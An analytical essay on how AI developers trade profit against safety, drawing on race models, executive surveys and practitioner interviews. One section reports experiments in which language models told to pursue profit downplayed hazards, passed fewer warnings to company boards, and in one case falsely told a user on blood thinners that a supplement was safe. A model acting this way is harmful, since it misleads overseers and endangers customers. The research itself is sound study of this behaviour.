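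The scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of the computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also runs the model with 25%. These are assumptions about a hypothetical future, so the results don't estimate the danger posed by any real lab.

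Taking computing power from customers reduces their service during the 18 months but doesn't delay any advances. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each new level of capability but also keeps the lab at each dangerous level for longer. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research frees up at the end.

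The best place to take computing power from depends mainly on what share of the lab's computing power customers could use after the 18 months. If they could use all of it, finishing late would hurt them a lot, so the lab should take computing power from customers first. If they could use none of it, some should also come from capability research. The answer changes when the customers' share is 63.5%.

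Gan finds that the timing of safety research matters a great deal. In the best plan paid for by customers, its share of all computing power starts above a third and falls back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early safety work is valuable because it reduces every later risk. The lab also gives up little revenue by doing it early, because it has less computing power and weaker models to offer customers at that stage.

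Under the plan, customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received, or about two months' worth. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under the lower assumption. Spending the same amount at a constant rate would reduce the chance only from 75% to 58%. Also taking some computing power from capability research would lower the 51% by less than one percentage point.

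These results depend on the starting shares of computing power. If capability research begins with more than 64% instead of 50%, slowing it is the cheaper way to increase safety, however much computing power customers could use. Gan thinks Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest this is the case.

The model can't show what a profit-seeking developer would do, because it has no prices and the lab follows the regulator's plan. Still, it suggests that a lab could greatly reduce risk without falling behind in capability if it accepted lower sales. As in the delay example, giving up two months of service is profitable only if the lab itself would lose enough in a catastrophe.

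### Races in which the winner takes the prize

Gan's lab has no rivals that respond to its choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

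A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose n teams have all chosen the same safety level s, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each additional win is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

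Every team therefore chooses complete safety if μ is at least e × n. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n). With three teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 1.5, that chance is 50%. Removing one team reduces it to 25%, while keeping all three but halving their enmity reduces it to zero. A high μ lowers the risk because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Each team in this model gets nothing after a disaster, so it has a strong reason to avoid one. It may still cut corners to keep a rival from winning. In the delay example, the company had two reasons to release early: some of the harm fell on others, and waiting sent customers to a rival.

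A lab may be reluctant to delay because it ignores the harm to its rivals and because waiting could reduce its chance of leading the market. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure these two reasons separately. Three labs race through the same 18-month scenario, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard (the sum of each month's risk) before a lab will accept it. If one rule bound all three labs, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would make up for earning profits a month later. A lab that decides alone needs 0.75 points because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates. If waiting also reduces its chance of leading the market, it needs 8.3 points.

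In the model, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. If the rule could add at most 12 months, the chance would still be 47%.

The contest for the market seems to matter far more than the harm to others largely because of how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then chose a contest strong enough to make them do so. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for less than half of the difference between racing and the common rule, on average.

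Safety work can also encourage labs to go faster. If every racing lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would respond by putting 75% of their computing power into capability research, up from 50%, because going faster would be less dangerous.

### Why the models disagree

Competition increases safety in Tsoy's model of travel agencies but reduces it in Armstrong's model of a race between teams. One reason is that an agency pays for its own accidents, so it can gain an advantage by having fewer of them. In the race, a disaster caused by one team hurts everyone, however careful the other teams are. Another reason is that safety costs an agency only money, whereas a team that takes more care loses ground to its rivals.

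Both results could be true of the same company. Competition may push a developer to stop its chatbot giving bad advice but discourage it from spending another month testing for biological weapons risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable investment in safety for many types of accident, but argues that frontier companies neglect research into catastrophic risks.

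Models of races also reach different conclusions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide fixed resources between speed and safety, and more competitors shift resources towards speed. Companies may keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

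Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. They model two companies that care only about profit but can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and if the leading company gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The companies race when this risk is low, but when it is high enough, racing at all times is no longer a stable outcome, and they can keep to the pace of safety knowledge without a government forcing them to.

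Whether companies race or keep a safe pace depends partly on how much they gain from progress. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit rises with its own capability, β the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Companies can't sustain a safe pace if the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), and they can't sustain permanent racing if it is above (1 − g)α. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, either outcome is possible. Both companies would be better off with the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

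Self-interest is enough to slow these companies because each can respond to the other. If one speeds up, the other can too, so the first gains little. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other.

This also explains why the two models give opposite advice about secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is lowest when nobody knows how capable any team is, because a team that knows a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is closer to how frontier developers behave, since they follow each other's releases and adjust their plans. But developers also use new models privately before release, which is the kind of secrecy that makes cooperation harder in their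 model.

Models also disagree about the value of being first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage to deploying first can lead a company to deploy too early. But companies may also wait too long, because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiments without paying for them. A developer that holds back a model may therefore just be waiting for a competitor to discover the problems.

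None of these race models has been fitted to data on real deployment decisions. They are useful because they show which facts matter, such as who pays for an accident and whether customers would return after a delay.

### When a developer values safety for its own sake

Suppose the developer in the delay example would bear 40% of the $50 billion loss, or $20 billion, and other people would bear $30 billion. If it cares only about profit, it releases at once, because its own loss is below the $30 billion at which it would delay. If it also cares about other people's losses, but counts each dollar of them as 50 cents, the incident is as bad for it as a loss of $20 billion + $15 billion = $35 billion, so it delays. It would delay at any value above about 33 cents.

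Under competition, the same level of concern may no longer justify a delay. If the delay also sends $600 million of business to a rival, it is worthwhile only if the developer counts the incident as a loss of more than $60 billion, which means valuing each dollar of other people's losses at more than $1.33. A company that takes safety seriously might therefore delay when it faces little competition but release at once in a race, even though its values haven't changed. An observer who saw only the second decision might wrongly conclude that the company cared only about profit.

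A developer with an ethical floor might refuse to release any model with more than a 2% chance of a serious incident. It would delay such a model by six weeks whether the delay cost $600 million or $1.2 billion. But the floor gives it no reason to reduce the risk of a model already at 1.9%, even if the repair is cheap.

One careful company may not make the whole industry much safer. In Gan's race model, if one of the three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, because they expect rivals to slow down if a company can convincingly commit to caution. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies considered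 society's losses as well as their own.

Caring about safety could also make a race more dangerous. A developer that believes only it can be trusted with powerful AI may see a rival's success as almost as bad as a disaster. In Armstrong's model, this attitude is an enmity close to 1, which leads teams to take fewer precautions. Such a developer might take more risks to win than a company content to come second in a profitable market. This is an exception to Askell and colleagues' view that motives other than profit rarely push against safety, and it means pure profit-seeking isn't always the worst case.

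## Forced-choice surveys and controlled experiments

Economic models assume what a company cares about, whereas management researchers have tried to measure it by asking executives. They often use a questionnaire that Aupperle gave to chief executives in 1981. It gives a score for each of Carroll's four domains, and researchers can compare these scores across industries and countries.

### Aupperle's questionnaire

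The questionnaire has twenty items, each with a statement about running a company and four answers, one per domain. In one item, respondents consider whose expectations a company should meet: those of stockholders, those of government and the law, society's hopes for charity, or society's ethical norms. They can divide up to ten points among the four answers. This makes the questionnaire a forced-choice instrument, because a point given to one answer can't be given to another. A manager's score in a domain is the average number of points he or she gave to its answers.

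Few managers would tell a researcher that ethics or the law is unimportant, so a questionnaire that lets them rate everything highly may reveal little about their priorities. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, explain that forced choice stops people from agreeing with every statement and avoids differences in how they read rating-scale labels. Forced choice can also reduce flattering answers if the options sound equally good. Aupperle's options may not, since obeying the law sounds better than pleasing stockholders.

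In Aupperle's study, chief executives of companies listed in the Forbes directory gave an average of 3.50 points to economic answers, 2.54 to legal, 2.22 to ethical and 1.30 to discretionary ones. This ranking matches the order of Carroll's pyramid.

Halpern and Snider (2012), in *Products That Kill and Corporate Social Responsibility*, put the same questions to defence companies, which researchers had left out because they assumed arms makers were irresponsible. They approached managers at all 1,082 firms that had supplied electronics to a US Army purchasing centre over three years, and analysed 166 replies. They compared the results with those from 22 earlier groups, and the table shows eight of the 23.

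| Group | Economic | Legal | Ethical | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top managers, Standard & Poor's register | 3.92 | 2.62 | 2.33 | 1.12 |
| Chief executives, Forbes directory | 3.50 | 2.54 | 2.22 | 1.30 |
| Chemical industry heads, UK | 3.49 | 3.15 | 2.29 | 0.98 |
| Chemical industry heads, US | 3.31 | 2.96 | 2.48 | 1.19 |
| Chemical industry heads, Sweden | 3.27 | 3.30 | 2.43 | 1.00 |
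| Defence managers, US | 3.03 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| Chemical industry heads, Germany | 2.86 | 3.21 | 2.46 | 1.42 |
| Business students | 2.75 | 2.59 | 2.75 | 1.74 |
| Average of all 23 groups | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.34 | 1.38 |

Nineteen of the 23 groups gave the most points to economic answers. The defence managers and the heads of German and Swedish chemical companies put legal answers first, and one group of business students gave economic and ethical answers the same score. Discretionary answers came last in every group.

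Halpern and Snider attribute the defence managers' high legal score to the detailed federal rules on military contracts. A company that breaks them can lose business and attract bad press. The German and Swedish chemical industries are also heavily regulated. But regulation can't be the whole explanation, because chemical companies in the US, the UK, France, Japan and Switzerland are heavily regulated too, and their managers put profit first. In Sweden the law led by only 0.03 points.

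Regulation can also move an activity from one domain to another. Halpern and Snider point out that federal rules already promote contracts for small and disadvantaged businesses, so a defence manager may regard awarding them as compliance, where another manager would regard it as generosity. Similarly, if a statute required AI developers to do a month of testing, their managers might give more points to the law and fewer to ethics while running the same tests as before.

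None of the 23 groups worked at an AI developer, and the questionnaire would suit one poorly because its discretionary answers are about charity and community work. How much a manager gives to charity may not indicate whether they would willingly delay a model's release by a month.

It is also unclear how much managers' answers reveal about their companies. Halpern and Snider assume that researchers can judge a company's responsibility from its managers' CSR orientation, but their own account of the defence industry gives reason to doubt this. In 1986, after a series of procurement scandals, 32 companies founded an initiative on business ethics, with written codes and staff training. A later study covering 1988 to 1992 found more ethical violations among members than among non-members. Companies with bad records may have been keener to join, but membership was still a poor guide to conduct.

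A company's legal form may help predict its executives' priorities. In *An Empirical Exploration of Measures of Social Responsibility*, Acar, Aupperle and Lowy (2001) sorted organisations into five types, from fully for-profit to fully nonprofit. The economic and social orientations of the top two levels of executives changed progressively across this range. This suggests that the leaders of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic might answer differently from those of an ordinary company. The study doesn't show whether the legal form shapes leaders' values or attracts people who already hold them.

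### Why economic and ethical scores move in opposite directions

Aupperle found that executives who gave more points to economic answers tended to give fewer to ethical ones. The points system itself produces much of this pattern, though Baden takes it to suggest that the more weight managers give to profit, the less they give to ethics.

Suppose a manager gives each domain 2.5 points and then becomes more interested in profit, raising its score to 4. The extra 1.5 points have to come from the other domains. If the manager takes them evenly, the ethical score falls from 2.5 to 2, even though the manager cares about ethics as much as before.

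Brown and Maydeu-Olivares give the general rule that if k scores always add up to the same total and all vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/(k − 1). This is because a constant total has zero variance. For four scores, each with variance v, and an average correlation of r, the variance of the total is 4v + 12rv, since each score pairs with three others. This equals zero only if r is −1/3.

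Researchers should therefore expect a correlation of about −0.33 between economic and ethical scores if profit has no special conflict with ethics. A much stronger negative correlation would suggest that managers take the points for profit mainly from ethics rather than from law or charity.

Aupperle also found that economic scores fell as the combined score for the other three domains rose. If every executive used all ten points on every item, that correlation would be exactly −1, whatever the executives believed. The Forbes averages total 9.56, so some executives probably left points unused, which weakens this built-in correlation but doesn't remove it.

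Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Suppose one manager's concern for the four domains has strengths of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and another's has strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If each divides ten points in proportion, both score 4, 3, 2 and 1, although the first cares twice as much about every domain. The defence managers' economic score was lower than the Forbes executives'. Halpern and Snider suggest that defence managers may have the stronger orientation to social responsibility, but the scores show only that the defence managers gave profit a smaller share of their points.

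In the defence results, Halpern and Snider found no significant negative correlation between any two domains, and the six correlations average about +0.23. They suggest that a negative correlation may appear only when the economic score is the highest. A simpler explanation is that either some managers handed out far more than ten points, perhaps by scoring each answer out of ten separately, or the published figures contain an error. The average scores add up to 9.97, so if nobody exceeded ten points, almost everyone must have used nearly all of them, and the totals could hardly have varied. Yet the reported variances and correlations imply that the totals had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Under either explanation, law's 0.2-point lead over profit is weaker evidence than it looks.

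A forced-choice questionnaire can still show the order of priorities within a group. The Forbes executives, for example, gave more to profit than to anything else. To compare people with each other, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares recommend a different scoring method, based on item response theory. It treats each choice as a comparison between underlying attitudes and estimates the strength of each attitude from the whole pattern of answers. Researchers would need each respondent's choices to use this method, not just the published averages.

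The distortion also shrinks as the number of scales grows. With 30 scales the average correlation is only about −0.03, but Carroll's model has four scales, so the distortion is larger. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples with both forced-choice and free ratings of personality, confirms that correlations between scores are lower in the forced-choice format, though the size of the effect varied considerably between tests.

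### Free ratings and a different order

Baden asked 400 people, mostly from the UK, India and the US, to rate four types of responsibility separately rather than divide a fixed number of points among them. They rated five examples of each type from 1 (not at all important) to 6 (very important). Legal responsibilities averaged 5.36, ethical 5.03, economic 4.93 and philanthropic 4.05.

The three highest averages are within half a point of each other, and forced choice is meant to prevent such bunching. But Baden then asked the same people to rank the four types of responsibility from 1 to 4, and the order stayed the same. The average rank was 1.97 for legal, 2.19 for ethical, 2.30 for economic and 3.32 for philanthropic, with no significant difference between ethical and economic. The question format is therefore unlikely to explain why her respondents put the law first while Aupperle's executives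 put profit first.

However, the two surveys had very different respondents. Aupperle surveyed chief executives. Baden recruited partly through her students, who approached relatives and other contacts, and partly through a website that pays people for small tasks. Only 175 of her 400 respondents worked in business, and 9% of those were directors, chairs or chief executives. The surveys were also more than three decades apart. Baden suggests that attitudes have changed, but she can't tell from her data whether the results differ because of the passage of time or because bosses answer differently from everyone else.

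Baden's business respondents offer a partial check. They too rated legal responsibilities highest, at 5.36, followed by economic ones at 5.02 and ethical ones at 4.97. The other respondents rated ethical responsibilities above economic ones, at 5.07 and 4.87. These differences are small and could all depend on wording. Baden's economic examples include maximising sales and maximising profit for the owners, while one legal example is simply to be law-abiding. A respondent could consider it essential for a company to make money but not care much about maximising sales.

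The result most relevant to AI comes from the 64 people who gave one of the two lowest ratings on a six-point scale when Baden asked how well the law covers the social and environmental effects of business. They ranked ethics first, at 1.85, followed by law at 2.29 and economic responsibilities at 2.51. They may want companies to follow their consciences where the law fails to protect the public, in which case people who think AI laws are weak may also expect more than compliance from developers. But Baden didn't change anyone's opinion of the law, so people who already cared a lot about ethics may have been more critical of it.

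In one study, 159 management students read about the economic, legal, ethical and philanthropic activities of 16 hypothetical organisations and judged how socially responsible each one was. The researchers used these judgements to calculate how much weight each student gave to each kind of activity. Ethical behaviour counted most, followed by legal behaviour, philanthropic behaviour and economic performance. All but one of the students applied their own standards consistently.

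This almost reverses the executives' order, but the two results are compatible because the students were judging whether a company deserved to be called responsible, while the executives were saying what matters in running one. People rarely call a company responsible because it makes money, so a student who gave profit no weight in the experiment might still put it first as a chief executive.

### Experiments close to a release decision

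Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which AI staff or executives choose whether to release a model. Some have studied related decisions, but most of these experiments lack the conflict between safety and income that makes a release decision hard.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Participants then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The team randomly told some of them that there were safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, told others that there were none, and told the rest nothing about safeguards.

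| What participants learned | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| No safeguards in place | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| Safeguards in place | 0.54 | 0.25 |

Among the AI researchers told that the company had no safeguards, 56% opposed the project and 22% supported it. Support was 56% among those told that it had safeguards, and about the same among those told nothing about them. This last group may have assumed that a company would take such precautions, or may not have thought about safeguards because nobody mentioned them.

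The experiment is good evidence that a lack of precautions can turn AI researchers against a project in principle. It is much weaker evidence of what they would give up to oppose one. The risk was to the AI system and not to people outside the company, and participants gave up nothing by opposing the project. They didn't have to consider lost revenue, a rival about to launch or the value of their own shares.

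*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) forces people to choose which of two values should have priority in a particular AI system. Each pair contains values that can conflict, such as privacy and performance or safety and transparency. The systems include one that predicts disease for a clinic and one that recommends films for a streaming company. The choices are about how a system should work once somebody has decided to use it. Better performance may bring in more money, but respondents don't weigh money directly.

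*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with more than a thousand US managers who buy or use AI. Some of them, chosen at random, saw information about one of four topics: a possible general AI law, the agencies that oversee their industry, existing law on matters such as accidents and employment, or data privacy.

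*How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' summary published by Brookings, reports that all four versions led managers to attach more importance to safety and reduced the number of business processes in which they intended to adopt AI. None made them more concerned about layoffs. Three also led managers to shift two to three percentage points of a hypothetical AI budget to planning their strategy, mostly from staff training and AI products from outside suppliers.

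Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of causation than Baden's subgroup. Just reading about the law changed what managers called important, so a survey of AI developers might give different results before and after a well-publicised new statute. It is less clear why the managers changed their minds, because reading about regulation may make a manager more worried about accidents or about lawsuits, and either could lead to a higher rating for safety. The managers also reported intentions, which they may not have acted on.

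Written ethical codes may have less influence than law. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that raised ethical problems. Telling some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had no observed effect on their decisions. The participants may have ignored the code, or they may already have agreed with it. Either way, a developer can't assume that publishing principles will change what its engineers decide.

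Researchers at the University of Chicago and Harvard have registered an experiment, *Ethical values in business decisions*, on whether corporations can "do evil without being run by evil people". Participants face a decision that is profitable but has ethical drawbacks. The researchers planned to finish in September 2026. The registration doesn't mention AI, but a company's structure could matter a great deal at an AI developer. A release there may need the agreement of engineers, safety staff, executives and directors, each of whom can leave the moral question to somebody else.

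A conjoint experiment, in which people judge many invented cases that differ in several ways at once, could measure developers' priorities more directly. Researchers might show executives a series of models ready for release, varying the revenue a delay would cost, the chance of a serious incident, whether the law requires further tests, and whether a rival has already launched.

The pattern of answers would help distinguish the different meanings of "rank". For example, an executive who accepts a delay that costs $100 million but rejects the same delay at $1 billion is probably weighing safety against money, rather than treating safety as an ethical minimum that must be met whatever the cost.

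Such an experiment would be difficult to run. Few people make release decisions at frontier developers, and they would have to trust the researchers not to leak their answers to regulators, journalists or competitors. They would also know that no actual money was at stake. Less senior staff are easier to recruit, but they may not make the final decision.

### Language models with a profit instruction

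Since 2026, researchers have also run controlled experiments to see whether AI models' answers change when a company tells them to pursue profit. Researchers can repeat a business decision thousands of times much more easily with a language model than with an executive. But the experiments measure how the models respond to instructions, not what the people who run AI companies value.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tested eight models from eight companies. Each model played an assistant that reported to the finance chief and board of a fictional maker of household cleaning products. In each trial, the model reviewed one of three documents, each containing an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring explanation from one of the company's experts. The first document showed workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. The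 second showed many more near-accidents on one shift than on the others, and the third described a cleaning product on the boundary between two hazard categories.

The conditions differed in only one paragraph of the model's instructions, which the control condition left out. In the main profit condition, this paragraph made the company's profitability the model's primary objective and warned against both escalating routine matters and missing serious risks. Another version also described the costs of both mistakes. The experiment ran each combination of document, instruction and model 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three language models, including one of the eight being tested, then judged whether each answer flagged the concern or accepted the expert's reassurance.

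The main profit instruction raised the share of answers that accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. It lowered the share of trials in which the models recommended telling the board by 13.9 points, from 74.4% to 60.5%. The version that listed the costs on both sides had smaller effects, of 5.4 points on acceptance and 8.4 points on telling the board.

The models still acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of their written reasoning, with or without the profit instruction, but the instruction changed how they used financial arguments. In the control condition, 56.0% of the reasoning included an argument that profit was a reason to raise the alarm, for example because an investigation costs less than a lawsuit. This fell to 46.1% under the main profit instruction, while the share that used profit to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. The models also rated the same incidents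 as less severe. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the main result doesn't depend on it. When the judges scored the answers without seeing the reasoning, the effect was 6.7 points.

The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted the reassurance about 21 percentage points more often under the main profit instruction, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini also changed by more than 15 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba hardly changed. With only eight models tested, it is uncertain how well the average effect applies to others. Most of the statistical checks support the effect, but the strictest one, which allows for both the differences between models and the small number of them, falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.060).

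A follow-up with four models tested other objectives, without the warning about escalating routine matters. It also suggests that the word "profit" isn't essential.

| Objective | Change in accepting the reassurance (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise growth | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 | 0.011 |
| Sound business judgement | +7.2 | 0.027 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 | 0.051 |
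| Safety only | +0.6 | 0.93 |

A critic could object that the models were just following instructions, since a company that asks for profit should expect a model to be less cautious. The paper responds that a model that simply followed instructions would also respond to a safety objective, and the models didn't. But a safety objective may add nothing if a model already treats safety as important, whereas a profit objective gives it something new to consider. A stronger reply to the critic is that the company had also told the models not to miss serious risks, and had a policy of reporting worrying safety trends to the board.

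The effect appeared only when the evidence was ambiguous. When the hazard was obvious and serious, every model flagged it. In a small preliminary test, the effect fell from about 20 points to 3 when o4-mini used more reasoning effort. Across five industries other than manufacturing, including healthcare and telecoms, a profit instruction also raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk, from 53.8% to 65.8%.

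In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested AI models in 32 scenarios across healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping, in which the more profitable products were also more likely to harm the customer. They ran each scenario at five levels of commercial pressure, ranging from no sales target to instructions to treat revenue as the only measure of success and leave out warnings that might put a customer off. One AI model played the customer, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the conversations for harm from 1 to 10.

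Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. Under the highest pressure, the failure rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for GPT-5.2, and between 17% and 41% for the other six models. Grok 4.1 had the highest rate. In one conversation, it told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions with the drugs, and discouraged the user from asking a doctor.

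Claude Opus 4.5 was judging itself as well as its competitors, so Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored some of the conversations, and both gave the Claude models higher scores by about the same margin. Human scores for 100 conversations also agreed closely with the judge's.

The "red line" in the title is similar to an ethical floor. A model that had one might promote an overpriced product but refuse to promote a dangerous one, so its harmful behaviour should become less common as the stakes rise. Petrova and Burden found no such decrease in any of the eight models, and in five of them harmful behaviour was more common when the stakes were higher.

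This is weaker evidence than the failure rates. A model that almost never fails, such as Claude Opus 4.5, has little room to improve as the stakes rise, so it may apply a minimum standard to minor harms as well. The more serious scenarios may also have been harder in other ways. Most of the models failed most often in healthcare, and a model might fail there because it had less training on medical conversations, not because it gave the danger little weight.

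The two experiments also differed in whether models were told to leave out warnings. Petrova and Burden's scenarios included this order at the highest level of pressure, so a model could do harm by following its instructions exactly. The models in the cleaning-products experiment received no such order but still passed fewer warnings to the board.

The differences between models show that a developer can train a model to resist a customer's demand to put sales above everything else. A developer that does so may lose business from companies that want an obedient salesperson, but it may gain business from companies that fear lawsuits. As with a delayed release, it is therefore unclear whether the developer put other priorities ahead of profit.

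The cleaning-products experiment is also directly relevant to release decisions if a developer uses its own models to summarise test results. A model instructed to support the company's growth might find an ambiguous sign that a new system could help attackers, describe it as minor and leave it out of the report to the board. The directors could then approve the release believing that they had put safety first.

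## What AI practitioners report in surveys and interviews

People who build AI products see what happens when a colleague raises a concern shortly before a launch. Researchers have interviewed or surveyed several thousand of them, mostly about responsible AI work, which includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 of these studies, the latest from August 2025. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. The evidence is also heavily Western. Deng and colleagues count 130 studies with participants from the United States, 62 with participants from the UK or the rest of Europe, and nine with participants from Asia. (Another passage of their review puts the US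 share of studies at 38% instead of about 80%, without explaining the difference.)

Most of the studies are about predictive systems, such as those that score loan applicants, and Deng and colleagues call for research on frontier developers. The results therefore describe the AI industry in general and show how commercial pressure affects the people who check AI products. A company deciding whether to release a model that can find software flaws may work differently.

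### Deadlines and the power to stop a launch

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and the complaint is as common in recent studies as in early ones. Participants say that the teams building the model or product set the timetable and budget, and the people who check for bias or privacy problems have to work within them. Some said they had time only for superficial tests, although they knew how to do deeper ones. Leaders often resist when staff propose work that would cost money or delay a launch.

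The pressure seems to be worse at startups, where staff may recognise the value of testing for bias but have little time for it while the company is struggling to survive. Startups may consider ethics only once their survival is secure, or they may weigh money against ethics as other companies do but be hurt more by a lost month of revenue.

The review is less clear about who can stop a launch. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies give someone explicit authority over such decisions and a way to raise concerns with senior managers. Some researchers have proposed internal review boards for high-stakes AI decisions, but such boards are rare and often lack clear authority.

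For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023. One participant, from a large manufacturer, said of the responsible AI team, "We're not in the business of saying 'stop.'" The team tried to steer projects instead, because it expected other staff to ignore it if it asked for too much.

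A participant from a social media company described a compromise called a "time-box". The product team agrees to delay deployment by a fixed number of weeks and has to show during that time that it is working on the problem. Teams accept this because they know when the delay will end. However, the team only has to show effort, not meet a minimum ethical standard. Wang and colleagues point out that this effort does little for users who are harmed after deployment.

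In both accounts, responsible AI staff can advise and negotiate but can't veto a launch. This may not be true everywhere. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems described a standard that the model hadn't met.

### Winning support with money, law and reputation

Wang and colleagues wanted to know what had persuaded companies to do more work on responsible AI. They used personal contacts, social media and referrals to recruit people who influenced their company's responsible AI priorities, or at least knew how the company set them. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products, and four were managers or executives.

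All 16 said fear of bad press was a major motive. Several kept examples of other companies' public failures to use in meetings. Good press had much less effect, except at one company that wanted to live up to an ethics award.

Nearly all of them also mentioned legal compliance, especially fines. One added that even a weak lawsuit can frighten a company, because the court process may expose embarrassing documents. Some companies went further than the law required, either to prepare for stricter rules or to convince regulators that stricter rules were unnecessary. Customers mattered too, particularly in healthcare and finance. Some companies that couldn't afford to compete with the largest developers on generative AI hoped to stand out by being more responsible.

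Staff learned to present proposals as ways to get what a team already wanted. One participant told a team eager to collect data that a more transparent system would get people to talk more, and so provide more data. This is a clever way to win support for transparency, but a company persuaded by it might end up with less regard for privacy.

Across the studies they reviewed, Deng and colleagues found four main ways to win support for responsible AI work: making it easier, pointing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, and citing current or expected regulation. None of the four is a direct ethical argument. This is decent evidence that staff expect economic and legal arguments to work best on their leaders, but weaker evidence that the leaders don't care about ethics, because a sympathetic manager may still need a business reason to justify the expense to everyone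 else. One of Wang and colleagues' participants also found that moral appeals often worked.

Making a business case for responsible AI also has drawbacks. Practitioners in many of the reviewed studies said it was more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. Wang and colleagues' participants said that responsible AI work tends to grow when the economy is good and shrink when it is bad. Fear of bad press can also backfire. One company doing responsible AI work avoided talking about it or making visible changes, in case journalists criticised the attempt.

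Surveys of managers have so far added little evidence about motives. According to Deng and colleagues, Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe found that companies struggle to put published guidelines into practice. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) combined a literature review with a survey of practitioners to rank 20 "motivators" of ethical AI. The top-ranked ones included building diverse teams, appointing people to oversee ethics, and enforcing privacy standards. These are mostly measures a company might take once it has decided to care about ethics, so the ranking doesn't show how managers weigh ethics against profit or the law.

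### Privacy, fairness and the public's priorities

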